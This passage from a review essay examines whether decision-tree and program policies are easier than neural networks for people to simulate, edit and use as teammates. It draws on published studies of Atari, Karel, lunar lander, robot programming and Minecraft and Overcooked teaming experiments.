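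A tree with 64 leaves has 63 tests, each with a feature and a cutoff, and 64 actions. That is 190 items to read.

| Controller | Items to read | Work for one action |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 76 | 64 multiplications, 64 additions, 11 comparisons |
| Balanced tree | 190 | 6 comparisons |
| Chain-shaped tree | 190 | up to 63 comparisons |

Lipton is right that a tree can have more to read than a network. A tree with K leaves has 3K − 2 items, so any tree with more than 26 leaves has more than this network. But following a single action takes much less work in the tree, even in the worst case, a chain.

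Definitions of simulatability often don't distinguish between following one path through a tree and inspecting the whole tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* relies on a depth limit to let people inspect a whole tree at once. A limit of 6 keeps every path to at most six tests, but the whole tree can still contain 190 items.

The item count also makes the network look simpler than it is. In a tree, each item matters only in the states that reach it. Someone who wants to know when the main engine fires can find the leaves with that action and write down the conditions on their paths. In the network, almost any weight can affect the action in almost any state. Each of the eight hidden units is either on or off, which gives up to 256 combinations, and in each one the action scores are different weighted sums of the inputs. The reader would have to work out which combinations occur before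 listing when the engine fires. For that question, the tree's 190 items are probably less work to inspect than the network's 76 parameters, and a tree would have to be several times larger to lose this advantage.

A fair comparison also needs two controllers that can land. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* reports results for a version of the task with continuous engine power, where a reward above 200 counts as success. Networks with 110 parameters averaged 231.6, though with a large standard error of 49.8. Ordinary trees with 32 leaves, distilled from a much larger network, averaged 184.7. Trees with a one-feature formula for each engine in each leaf, the type the paper prints as its readable example, averaged 190.1. Allowing two features in each formula raised this to 258.4. The trees that were easiest to read therefore averaged just under 200, so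 a reader may have to choose between a compact network and a tree made more complex to perform as well.

### Programs made of weighted sums

The calculation above used a tree that tests one feature at a time. An oblique tree tests weighted sums of features, and it can be equivalent to a neural network. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) trains a small network and translates it into an oblique tree that gives exactly the same outputs.

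The translation works because a ReLU unit has only two modes. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs. The tree asks about the units one at a time, and each leaf holds the sum for one combination. Orfanos and Lelis give an example with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. For the inputs x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5, the path through the tree is:

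```
-2.7*x1 - 0.8*x2 - 0.4 > 0 ?     -1.35, so unit 1 is off
 0.2*x1 + 2.0*x2 + 0.6 > 0 ?     -0.30, so unit 2 is off
 1.0*x1 - 0.1*x2 + 1.2 > 0 ?      1.75, so unit 3 is on
return 1.2*x1 - 0.12*x2 + 2.84    3.5
```

The network multiplies the third unit's output by 1.2 and adds 1.4, which also gives 3.5. But the network has 13 parameters, while the full tree, with seven tests and eight leaves, has up to 45 numbers.

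The gap grows quickly with size. Applied to the lander network, the same method gives a tree with up to 2,047 tests, each with up to eight weights and a constant. Every path has 11 tests, eight for the hidden units and three to find the highest score. Following one path can take 88 multiplications, compared with 64 for the network, because the tests for the second layer use all eight inputs instead of the outputs of four units. By both of Lipton's measures, this program is harder to read than the network it came from.

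A ReLU network can be rewritten as a program that contains only "if", "else" and weighted sums. Orfanos and Lelis say that earlier work had already used this language for programmatic policies. If every program in the language counts as interpretable, so does every ReLU network, however large. Orfanos and Lelis acknowledge that they assumed oblique trees, which are programs of this kind, to be interpretable and did not evaluate this.

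Orfanos and Lelis also translated networks with 32 hidden units into programs. A complete tree would have more than four billion tests, so they kept only the branches that the policy used while acting. This left about 200 to 5,000 branches across eight control tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the pruned program had about 2,000 branches and earned 11,428, compared with 7,741 for programs of depth six. They accept that the longer programs may be less interpretable.

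A small tree is still easier to inspect than a network. If a tree has seven tests, each on one feature, a reader has only seven short comparisons to check, even if a network can reproduce the tree. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, proved a related equivalence, but for a special type of network whose output depends only on which units are on. They stress that equivalent models can differ greatly in size. A network of this type with M units can represent a tree with 2^M − 1 tests, but their construction for converting an arbitrary tree of depth T into a network uses 2^T − 1 units, one for each test. The network can be much smaller than the tree only when the tree's tests share weights in a particular pattern, which most oblique trees don't have.

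How easy a program is to inspect therefore depends on how many tests it has and how many features each test uses. Orfanos and Lelis can reduce the number of features by penalizing large weights in training, which pushes some of them to zero. This works well for networks with one hidden layer, where each unit's weights directly become a test. In deeper networks, a weight in a later test disappears only if a combination of weights is zero or cancels out. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* adds that the penalty tends to leave weights close to zero instead of exactly zero, so they must still appear in the program.

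The experiment by Slack and colleagues also suggests that weighted sums cause much of the difficulty. People calculating a model's output by hand made nearly as many errors with a logistic regression, which is one weighted sum, as with a neural network, which has several. The difference was not significant. People did have more trouble with the network when the input changed and they had no new worksheet, so the layers add some difficulty.

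### Constants without meaning

A program can be short and still contain numbers that nobody can interpret. Orfanos and Lelis print a policy for balancing a pendulum that has a single test:

```
7.78 - 15.7*x - 21.7*y - 8.48*s <= 0
```

Both branches of the program contain a PID formula with nine weights. One of those weights is 0.12 in the first branch and −0.25 + 0.75x + 1.04y + 0.41s in the second, where x and y are the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle and s is its rotation speed.

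The ratios 0.75/15.7, 1.04/21.7 and 0.41/8.48 are all about 0.048, so if z stands for the left side of the test, the weight in the second branch is 0.12 − 0.048z. The policy starts from 0.12 and reduces it in proportion to z whenever z is positive. One hidden unit does exactly this, and Orfanos and Lelis trained this policy as a network with one hidden unit. The relationship is explicit in the network, but the program splits it between two branches, so readers have to divide the coefficients to find it.

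Sometimes a reader can remove the constants. Orfanos and Lelis also translated a MountainCar policy with one hidden unit. They noticed that the velocity term outweighed the others, and reduced the program to "accelerate the way the car is already moving". The average reward fell only from 92.8 to 92.2. But they could see which term dominated only because they knew the typical values of position and velocity, which aren't in the program.

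The fertilizer program of Kohler and colleagues (2024) is a harder case because it has a simple original to compare with. The expert's doses on days 39, 45 and 80 are 27, 35 and 54 units. The published program doesn't define "nitrogen", and it lists only five actions although its five tests need six. The following arrangement fits the schedule if "nitrogen" means the total applied so far and the missing action is to apply nothing:

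```
if nitrogen - days_planting < -17.5:
    if nitrogen - grain_weight < 13.5:
        if nitrogen - days_planting < -39.5:
            if nitrogen - maize_growing < -5: apply 0
            else:                             apply 27
        else: apply 0
    else:
        if nitrogen - biomass < -930.64: apply 54
        else:                            apply 35
else: apply 0
```

At first the total is zero, so nitrogen minus days falls below −39.5 on day 40, and the program applies 27 units. (The one-day difference from the schedule may come from how the simulator counts days.) The total is now 27, and 27 − 45 = −18, so the first test succeeds again on day 45. The plants are still small, so the program applies 35. That brings the total to 62, and 62 − 80 = −18, so the test succeeds a third time on day 80. By then the biomass is high enough for the dose of 54.

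One cutoff, −17.5, produces two different dates, neither of which appears in the program. The cutoff works for both because the gap between the total and the day happens to be the same each time. The total also records how many doses the crop has received, though no variable name suggests this.

The program's actions match the schedule exactly, but the two are different rules. If someone had already spread 10 units by hand, the schedule would still give the first dose on its usual day, while the program wouldn't give it until day 50, when 10 − 50 = −40.

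Kohler and colleagues defend tests on the difference between two features because in Atari games that difference is often a distance, such as how far the player has moved since the last frame. This is a good argument when both features are positions, but nitrogen minus days has no such meaning, since one is an amount of fertilizer and the other a length of time. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a model is decomposable only if people can understand every part without additional tools. To understand this program, a reader needs at least a calendar and some arithmetic. A network trained on the same schedule would probably be no clearer, but the program still explains the rule poorly, given that the rule fits in one sentence.

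### Nesting, negation and loops

The fertilizer program also shows how nesting makes a program harder to read. To work out when it applies 35 units, the reader must combine one test that succeeds with two that fail: the total minus the grain weight is *not* below 13.5, and the total minus the biomass is *not* below −930.64. None of these conditions is on the line that sets the dose. In a balanced tree with 64 leaves, every action depends on six conditions, and on average half of them are negated.

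Software engineers have tried to measure such effects. One metric, mentioned by Slack and colleagues, is *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a program. When every branching point has two exits, this is the number of branching points plus one. The fertilizer program has five tests, so it scores 6. Seeder, the Karel program that fills a grid with markers, has three "while" loops and two "repeat" loops, so it also scores 6. The ordinary cart-pole tree and the Karel program for the maze both score 4. The metric counts a loop the same as a simple "if". In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino and colleagues (2017) compared many code metrics with how well developers understood pieces of code, and found that none of them captured this understanding.

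Loops cause a problem that neither trees nor ordinary networks have, because a program with loops can act differently on the same sensor readings. Suppose that a blocked move turns the Seeder robot around, as it probably does. On its second trip along the first column, the robot crosses row 2 facing down, finds no marker there and moves on. On its third trip, it reaches the same cell facing the same way, again finds no marker, and puts one down. All five of its sensors give the same readings both times, but on the second trip it has made only four of the ten moves in the "repeat" loop, and on the third it has made all ten.

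A reader who sees only the robot and its surroundings therefore can't predict its next action without also knowing how many repetitions remain. In this respect a feed-forward network, which keeps no memory between steps, is easier to inspect, because its inputs are enough to determine its output. (A recurrent network does keep a memory, and its memory is a list of unlabelled numbers, which is worse than a loop counter.)

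Orfanos and Lelis point out that their translation can't produce loops, and that some tasks benefit from instructions such as "while not facing a wall, move to the right". Without the loop, a policy has to encode the same behaviour as separate decisions at each step.

### What a long tree still allows

Even a tree too large to read from start to finish has practical advantages. The first is that people can trace exactly how it chose an action. Kohler and colleagues (2024) say that the deep trees of Bastani and colleagues are not simulatable, but that one can always compute the rules behind a particular action. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, ten conditions determine each action. People can also trace a neural network exactly, but they get a list of intermediate sums, which seldom explains much.

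A reader can also search a program's text. One of the six tests in a Pong program by Kohler and colleagues uses the opponent's vertical position, although the ball's position is what matters in the game. The two positions are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so watching the agent would hardly reveal this, but searching the program for "Enemy" reveals it at once. In a fully connected network, the opponent's position normally has some weight in every unit of the first layer, and finding those weights doesn't show whether they matter.

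The third advantage is that software can check a tree region by region. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* gives the example of an engineer who wants to limit a car's acceleration whenever a person is within five metres. If each test uses one feature, every leaf covers a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The software starts at the top of the tree with no limits and adds or tightens one at each test. It then looks for boxes that include situations with a person within five metres and whose leaves allow too much acceleration. The time this takes is proportional to the number of tests times the number of features. For neural networks, the paper describes the equivalent problem as NP-complete at best.

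That difference matters for large networks. The lander's network has eight hidden units, so a computer can check all 256 combinations, but a large network can have too many to check. Translating it into an oblique tree doesn't avoid this problem, because the number of leaves can double with every unit. Software can check each leaf quickly, but there may be billions of them. Searching the tree doesn't help either, because most of its tests involve most of the features.

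The engineer can use these operations to answer questions they already have in mind. The operations are less useful for working out what to ask, which was the difficulty with the marker left against the wall in the first Karel example. If nobody thinks to ask about people near the car, looking at the tree's boxes won't prompt the question.

### Which comparisons with networks exist

In at least three experiments, people worked through both a tree and a network. The results favoured the tree in all three, but none compared a large tree with a compact network, the comparison Lipton's argument is about.

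In the largest study, by Slack and colleagues, participants did better with trees on every task. The networks had one hidden layer of three units according to a footnote, but the worksheet printed in the paper shows two such layers. With two inputs, that worksheet requires 18 multiplications, less than a third as many as the lander network. The trees had no depth limit, but they only had to fit artificial data with two to five features.

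The other two, the cart-pole study by Silva, Killian and colleagues and the driving study with formulas in the leaves, were much smaller, and the cart-pole network was just a set of weighted sums. Kohler and colleagues (2024) also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy. The researchers' tree programs got the best ratings, but they were compared only with other supposedly readable methods, not with an ordinary network.

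The translation by Orfanos and Lelis would allow a cleaner experiment, because the network and the oblique tree always choose the same action. Researchers could give each to a different group, and any difference in the results would come from the form alone. A third group could read an ordinary tree distilled from the same network. If the lander calculation is a guide, people would predict single actions fastest with the ordinary tree, slower with the network, and slowest with the oblique tree.

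## Can people edit a policy program and get the behaviour they intended?

The experiments described so far only asked people to read policies. Many papers also claim that policy programs are *editable*, meaning that someone who dislikes what the agent does can fix the program without training a new one. That claim covers three groups: the researchers who built the system, other programmers, and the people who will use the agent. The researchers know the system's variables and often know the fault already. Other programmers have to learn the language and find the fault, and users may not be able to program at all. A successful edit by the researchers is therefore weak evidence that the other two groups could make one.

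### Edits by the people who built the program

In a 2024 paper, Kohler and colleagues presented INTERPRETER, an algorithm that distils a neural network into a small tree and prints the tree as Python code. They edited the programs it produced for three Atari games.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies and picks up divers. The manual's stated goal is to retrieve as many divers as possible, but the agent earned its reward for killing enemies. Both the network and the program therefore failed to bring the divers they had collected to the surface. The repair was one rule at the top of a 32-node program:

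```
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

The share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

This is a large improvement, but it is little evidence of whether the program is readable. The new rule runs first and overrides everything below it, so its author doesn't need to understand the rest, which includes a test that subtracts a submarine's horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. The same rule would also work in front of a neural network, with the agent going up if the condition holds and otherwise doing what the network chooses. The measure is also weaker than the goal, because one diver per game counts as a success, and it doesn't measure what the agent loses by no longer shooting or dodging on its way up.

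In Pong, the faulty test used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. They could leave the cutoff at 0.25, presumably because the two normalized positions are nearly equal in ordinary play. The edited program performed as well as before in the ordinary game and maintained that performance in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Delfosse and others had earlier dealt with the same problem by hiding the opponent and training a new network.

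This edit depends more on the program's text, since the editor has to find the right test. One could still try the same change on a network with named inputs, by feeding it the ball's position in place of the opponent's. But with the program, the editor can also see that the opponent's position matters and which test uses it.

The third example is closer to retraining than to editing. No single INTERPRETER program with 16 to 64 nodes matched the network at Tennis, so Kohler and colleagues distilled two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and chose between them by checking which player is higher on the screen. The combination beat the single programs with 32 and 64 nodes.

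Kohler and colleagues knew what was wrong before they made these edits. The earlier paper had described the problems in Pong and Seaquest. They also calculated which features most influenced the Seaquest program and watched it play. They found a similar fault in Kangaroo using the same methods: the agent fights monkeys instead of climbing up to save its joey. They report no edit for that game.

The variables available to a policy program limit what anyone can repair. If the description of the Seaquest state leaves out the oxygen level, for instance, the agent can't learn to respond to it and an editor can't write a rule about it.

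### A survey about editing without any editing

Kohler and colleagues also asked the 19 practitioners in their Pong survey about editing. Participants saw the INTERPRETER program, a set of polynomial equations, a long list of numerical rules, and nine weighted logic rules. They gave each one four ratings from 0 to 10, including one for "your ability to easily correct the programs, in case of suboptimal behavior". The INTERPRETER program came first on this rating too.

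Participants did not have to correct any of the policies. The instructions told them to look at all four first, and added that they did "not have to carefully read them". Their answers are therefore first impressions of how easy an edit would be.

The presentation also helped the tree program. The program originally used the game's action names, LEFT and RIGHT, although the paddle moves vertically. The researchers renamed these DOWN and UP for the survey, but the list of numerical rules kept LEFT and RIGHT, with a note explaining what they meant. The form asked for participants' names, which may have discouraged any who knew the researchers from giving low ratings. Kohler and colleagues call the study limited and want to repeat it with people outside machine learning.

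### Programmers new to the language

Trivedi and colleagues had three people try to improve synthesized Karel programs that only partly worked. The participants had programming experience but didn't know the language or the tasks. For each task, the researchers ran their synthesis algorithm five times and chose the program with the median reward.

Participants had 30 minutes per program, including the time they needed to learn the language and work out what the program did. They first tried to improve it with at most five changes to its statements, then started again with at most three. The screen showed the robot running the current program, along with its reward and the best reward so far. The table gives the average rewards, with standard deviations in brackets:

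| Task | Original | Up to 3 edits | Up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 (0.07) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| FourCorners | 0.25 | 0.75 (0.35) | 0.92 (0.12) |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.00) |

Trivedi and colleagues report an average improvement of 97% with three edits and 125% with five. FourCorners accounts for most of both averages because its original reward was so low.

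The averages also hide differences between people. FourCorners asks for a marker in each corner of the grid. If each corner is worth 0.25, the only three scores with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.35 are 0.25, 1 and 1. So two people solved the task completely with three edits, and the third didn't improve the reward. The TopOff figures for three edits fit the same pattern, with scores of 0.86, 1 and 1.

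The original FourCorners program consists mostly of about thirty right turns in a row, followed by an instruction to put down a marker. One participant turned it into a perfect solution by building two loops and a move around its last lines:

```
repeat 4:
    repeat 9:
        move
    put_marker
    turn_right
```

This solves the task, but it's closer to writing a new program than to repairing the old one. The editor had to understand the language and the goal, but hardly needed the long list of turns. The number nine also makes the solution specific to one grid size. Trivedi and colleagues use a 100 × 100 grid elsewhere to test whether programs generalize. On that grid, the robot would walk a small square and put at most one marker in a corner. Replacing "repeat 9" with "while front is clear" would avoid this, but the reward on the screen gave participants no reason to prefer it.

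The live reward makes it hard to tell how much reading the programs helped people edit them. People could try an edit and undo it if the reward fell, much as a search algorithm does. A group that edited without the live reward would have shown how much people could predict about an edit's effect from the program text.

### End users and robot programs

Several recent studies let people with little programming experience change robot programs using a language model. They mostly test the whole system, including the model, rather than whether the person can find a fault in the program.

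In *Cocobo*, Ge, Dai and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people with limited programming experience to program a service robot. GPT-4 wrote the code from a conversation and displayed it as a flowchart, and participants could change either one. The robot could go to a place, speak, ask a question or check whether a person was in front of it. All 16 completed the three tasks, and 10 did so within the 25 minutes allowed for each. Most found the flowchart intuitive, but three found it challenging without basic programming knowledge. One participant said after an update, "I'm not sure where it made changes". A user who can't tell what changed can ask for a repair but can't check that the rest of the program stayed the same.

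*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning* (2025) comes closer to a repair task. Ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, started with the same faulty plan, in which a robot wiped only the top part of a tray. They had to get the robot to clean the whole surface. They described each change to a language model, then rated whether the new plan matched the request. But the instructions told them what the fault was, and a person can see an unwiped tray without reading the plan.

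*RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) studied faults that are harder to see. Eighteen participants, aged 19 to 68, used GPT-4o to write programs for a robot arm. Half also had "critics", programs that check the simulated motion for collisions, high joint speeds, excessive use of space, dangerous gripper movements and gaps that could trap a hand. When a critic found a problem, the user could press a button to ask the language model to fix it.

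The researchers used the same five critics to score the final programs from 0 to 10. People who had the critics scored higher on the tasks of sorting recycling (6.78 against 5.56, p = 0.026) and sorting apples by ripeness (6.67 against 5.44, p = 0.027). The difference was not significant for preparing breakfast, the hardest task (5.56 against 3.89, p = 0.221).

These scores favour the people with critics, who could see during the task how the researchers would mark their work. The scores also don't measure whether the robot completed the task, so a robot that never moved would probably get full marks. One participant did complain that a fix kept the robot stuck trying to avoid an object, when the sensible thing was to move above it.

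The buttons also let people repair a program without reading it. One participant said of the fixes, "I didn't really analyze it or take it in". In a separate test without users, the language model and the critics revised programs for the same three tasks up to five times and scored 8, 8 and 7, higher than the average of the people who had critics on every task. This doesn't show that people made the programs worse, because each task was apparently run only once and a program can score well without doing its job. But the improvements in the study can't be attributed to people's understanding of the code.

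*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2026) compared people against an AI assistant working alone. A *behavior tree* is a robot program built from actions, checks and nodes that decide what to try next. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order until one fails, and a "fallback" node runs them until one succeeds. Sixty people built such trees by dragging nodes around a screen. In some versions of the interface, the assistant suggested improved trees, which people could accept, edit or run in a simulation.

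People with the full assistant did better than people with no assistant and better than the assistant on its own, which suggests that people contributed something the algorithms lacked. But participants were building programs towards a known goal, with a simulation to check each attempt, and good solutions had only about 15 nodes. Early tests had suggested that users couldn't write trees to handle random events in the 15 minutes available, so the researchers made every task predictable. A repair that works in one predictable run may fail on a real robot when an object slips.

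In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), a study outside robotics, errors largely halted the progress of people with almost no programming experience. They struggled to describe the error to the language model, so they depended on the model to debug itself. Participants also found it hard to tell whether the model's edit had done everything they asked and nothing else, even though they could see changes to both the program and its output.

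### How a small edit can change behaviour elsewhere

Checking an edit is especially hard for a policy because the program acts repeatedly. If someone changes one leaf of a classifier tree, only the inputs that reach that leaf get a different answer. In a policy, the new action leads to a different next state, which may reach a branch that nobody edited.

Even an edit that rarely applies can affect most episodes. If an edit has an independent 1% chance of changing the agent's action at each step, it changes at least one action in about 87% of 200-step cart-pole episodes (1 − 0.99^200).

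Its effects can also be the opposite of what the editor intended. Suppose a cart-pole policy balances the pole but lets the cart drift off the right end of the track, at 2.4 units. The obvious repair is a new rule at the top:

```
if position > 2: push left
```

Pushing the cart left makes the pole rotate to the right. In the standard simulator, nine left pushes in a row tip an upright pole past the 12-degree limit. If the cart crosses the mark at 0.5 units per second with the pole upright, it needs about seven pushes to return to it. By then the pole leans about 7 degrees to the right and is rotating too fast to catch, so it falls even though the cart stays on the track.

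When the cart is too far right, the policy can bring it back safely only by pushing *right* first, so that the pole leans left, and then following the pole. The oblique policy pushes right if 3 × angle + spin is greater than zero. Adding small multiples of the cart's position and velocity to this sum produces the safe return. The edited policy pushes right slightly more often when the cart is too far right, which looks like the wrong direction to anyone who reads the test without knowing the physics.

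People can also go wrong when they edit loops. The Seeder program tells the robot to move ten times when there are only seven cells ahead, so a reader might change ten to seven to tidy it up. If a blocked move turns the robot around, then under the edited program it marks rows 1, 8, 2, 6 and 4 of the first column, lands on row 4 again, and moves to the next column, leaving three cells in the first column empty.

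Distilled programs also learn only from states that the network or earlier trees reached. An edit can take the agent to states that none of them visited, where the rest of the program is unreliable. The Seaquest rule probably does this by sending the submarine upwards much more often, so the tests below it may have been fitted to few examples of the states that follow.

### Repairing a network instead

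Neural policies can be edited too. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026), a language model repaired a neural robot policy that could do a task but failed when the instruction was worded in certain ways. For example, the robot turned on the stove when given the usual instruction, but picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source". The best repair changed 65 rows of the table that converts words into numbers. On 335 new instructions that contained an edited word, success rose from 74.3% to 87.5%. The outcome didn't change for any of the 430 new instructions without an edited word.

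*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) shows that such repairs often fail. Seven copies of the language model Claude Opus each received a different failing robot task. They could diagnose the fault and use up to 96 practice episodes, but never saw the 64 episodes in the final test. Only one of the seven passed. In that task, the robot was supposed to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl, but let go too early, and the editor traced this to the wording of the instruction. Its change raised successes from 11 to 27 out of 64, fixing 22 episodes that had failed and breaking 6 that had succeeded. Two other edits made no clear difference, and the remaining four editors submitted the original policy.

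The editors in both papers were language models with tools for examining the network, so the results don't show that a person could do the same. But they weaken the argument that a policy must be a readable program before anyone can correct it without retraining. Both papers also report side effects in more detail than the INTERPRETER and Karel experiments do.

### What a sound editing test needs

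A good test would start with a fault that the participants haven't seen. Researchers could change one cutoff in a decision tree that lands a spacecraft, so that the craft lands too hard when it approaches from the left. Some participants should get the tree without the fault, to measure how often people "repair" a program that already works. To avoid choosing only easy faults, the researchers could draw them at random from real failures, as *Program Repair* (2022) did with eight software bugs.

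Participants would also need a goal in words, such as "land gently from either side". They could run the program from a few practice positions, but the researchers would score it from others. Otherwise people could tune it to the practice positions, just as the "repeat 9" solution was tuned to its grid. The main result would be the share of people whose edited program meets the goal. To detect a difference between success rates of 30% and 60% with 80% power, a study needs about 40 people per group, far more than the three in the Karel experiment.

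The researchers should time how long people take to find the fault, change the program and check the result. Checking can take a large part of the total. *IntRepair* (2018) had 30 graduate students repair errors in ordinary software, and they reported spending around 35% of their time checking whether the repair was correct. Validating a repair that someone else wrote is a substantial enough task that *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) tested a tool for it on 28 programmers. When a language model writes a robot's program, this kind of validation may be most of what the user does.

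Researchers can measure an edit's side effects by running the original and edited programs from the same starting positions and counting the episodes the edit fixes and the episodes it breaks. An average can hide the broken episodes. An edit that fixes 22 episodes and breaks 6 has the same net result as one that fixes 16 and breaks none, but a safety engineer would probably prefer the edit that breaks none. The test should also include starting positions unrelated to the fault.

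Researchers should test retraining in the same way and record how much human and computer time it takes. Kohler and colleagues can distil a program in a few minutes, but they first trained each Atari network for 20 million steps. When the reward is wrong, as in Seaquest, someone must also write a better one, which can go wrong just as an edit can. Retraining may still be the better choice if it fixes the fault without breaking anything else.

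The most informative comparison would be with a group that can add rules in front of the policy but can't see the policy. This group could still write the Seaquest rule after watching a few games. If people who can read the program do no better, their success doesn't come from reading it.

Even a well-designed laboratory test may underestimate how careful people would be with their own robots. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (2021) points out that researchers set up laboratories to keep participants safe, so participants may program less cautiously there. It also reports a shortage of studies outside the laboratory, where a bad edit could damage something the user owns.

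## Does a readable policy help a person who works with the agent?

Unlike someone editing a policy, who can stop the robot and think, someone working beside the robot has to do their own share of the job while it runs.

Reading a teammate's policy can help the pair only if it changes what the person does. A builder who sees that the robot is about to fetch stone can go for wood instead. But each look at the policy takes time away from building, so it saves time on average only if the chance that it leads to a better plan, multiplied by the time that plan saves, is greater than the time the look takes.

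Suppose a better plan saves 30 seconds. A slow player, who often misjudges the robot, finds a better plan in 10% of looks, and a fast player in 2%. Reading a short status message takes 1 second, and reading a decision tree takes 4. With these invented numbers, the average gain or loss per look is:

| Player | Time saved | Net effect of message | Net effect of tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3.0 s | +2.0 s | −1.0 s |
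| Fast | 0.6 s | −0.4 s | −3.4 s |

The same display can therefore help one person and slow down another. The table is based on the assumption that the tree leads to better plans no more often than the message does. But a tree also contains the conditions for the robot's later actions, so it could save more time if the person can use that information.

### Building a house with a robot

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. A person and a simulated robot had to build a four-level house from 89 pieces, which only the person could place. The robot chopped wood, mined stone and crafted tools, and put whatever it could spare in a shared chest. The person couldn't send it messages but could see its view of the game.

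The researchers wrote the robot's policy by hand as two decision trees, each with two levels of tests and four leaves. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the robot's next task. The second tree had five versions for different phases of the build. The researchers used a pilot study with 30 people to adjust the trees so that the robot would cooperate well.

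In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each of three displays: no explanation, a status message such as "Mine Andesite Stone", or the trees with the active path highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted the game to test *situational awareness*, a person's understanding of what is happening around them. They asked about three levels of it:

- Perception: what is in the chest, or what is the robot doing now?
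- Comprehension: does the robot consider the amount of wood in the chest when it decides?
- Projection: what will the robot do next, or what could the person do to make it chop wood?

The displays made no significant difference to perception. Comprehension was better with the message than with no explanation (p < 0.05), and better with the trees than with the message (p < 0.05). The trees also improved projection compared with no explanation (p < 0.05).

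The comprehension result is the least surprising, because the trees list the facts that the robot considers. Someone who remembered the display could answer many of these questions without working anything out. Projection is closer to the forward simulation tests described earlier, and the projection result suggests that people can use a small tree to anticipate an agent when they have no other task.

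### Faster and slower builders

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience played the game themselves. Each person first built the house alone, then built it with the robot three times, once with each display, in random order. The researchers told them they would meet three different robots, although all three ran the same program. Half the participants saw explanations of both trees, and the other half saw explanations of only the tree that chose the robot's tasks.

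Paleja and colleagues noticed that the times for the solo builds formed two clusters, and called the 17 faster people experts and the 13 slower ones novices. The two groups responded differently:

| Group | Comparison | Build time | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Message vs no explanation | Shorter with message | < 0.05 |
| Novices | Message vs trees | Shorter with message | < 0.05 |
| Novices | Trees vs no explanation | No significant difference | |
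| Experts | Either explanation vs none | Longer with explanation | < 0.05 |
| Experts | One tree explained vs both | Shorter with one | < 0.05 |

So the trees, which had given spectators the best understanding, didn't significantly speed up either group of players.

The evidence for these differences is fairly weak. For experts, the comparison of either explanation with none only just passed the threshold for significance (t = 2.09, with a threshold of about 2.03). That test also combines the message with the trees, so it doesn't establish that the trees alone slowed experts down. The comparison of one tree with both is between different people, and only 17 experts were split between the two groups. Paleja and colleagues also chose the split into novices and experts after seeing the solo times, and they tested each group separately instead of testing whether the effect of the display depends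 on a player's speed. The entry requirement also meant that the "novices" were not beginners.

Showing the trees made nobody measurably faster at building, but experts and novices both rated the robot with visible trees as more intelligent, felt closer to it and considered it a better teammate than the robot with no explanation. Paleja and colleagues also write in their discussion that all users found it more trustworthy, but the difference in trust was significant only among the 15 people who saw one tree explained. A developer who relied on the ratings would probably choose the tree display.

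### Was attention the problem?

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts lost more by paying attention to the explanations than they gained from knowing the robot better. The results have the same pattern as the invented numbers above, where novices gain from a short message and experts lose time with any explanation. Experts did worse with two trees than with one, which also fits this pattern.

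However, the study didn't measure how long people looked at the display or how often they changed their plans. Its most direct measure of the burden was a workload questionnaire, and the displays made no significant difference to the answers. This result doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't rule it out either, since occasionally losing a few seconds might not feel like hard work.

The researchers also didn't test situational awareness during the second experiment, because the interruptions would have affected the build times. They assumed that each display gave players the same understanding it had given spectators. A player might have ignored the trees, or studied them and found nothing useful, and the build times can't distinguish these cases.

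Players may have found it hard to act on what they learned from the trees. The robot put its spare materials in the chest whatever the player expected, so a player could just check the chest. The robot's choices depended on what the player was doing, so players could influence it by doing something else. But only the player could build, so a player who stopped building to steer the robot delayed the house. Recording players' eye movements and actions would help to separate the burden of reading a tree from the difficulty of using what they had read.

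A shorter explanation might make a prediction easier to act on. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of 286 people, compared decision trees with five other kinds of explanation and with no explanation. Its abstract highlights the benefits of counterfactual explanations, which describe what must change for the agent to act differently. A busy teammate might find "the robot will chop wood if you start building" more useful than the tree that contains this rule.

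### Seeing the policy, changing it, or getting a better teammate

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) showed participants the policy only between rounds of Overcooked, so no one had to read it while playing. In this game, two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering soups.

The 50 participants played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separated the cooks, so they had to pass items across. In Optional Collaboration, each could cook alone, but soups that mixed onions and tomatoes earned more points, and sharing ingredients made these easier to produce. The researchers assigned ten people to each of five groups:

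| Group | Teammate's policy | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Tree | Person views and edits the tree |
| Self-updating | Tree | Algorithm updates the tree, person views it |
| View | Tree | Person views the tree |
| Hidden | Same tree as view group | Person sees a pause screen |
| Network | Neural network | Person sees a pause screen |

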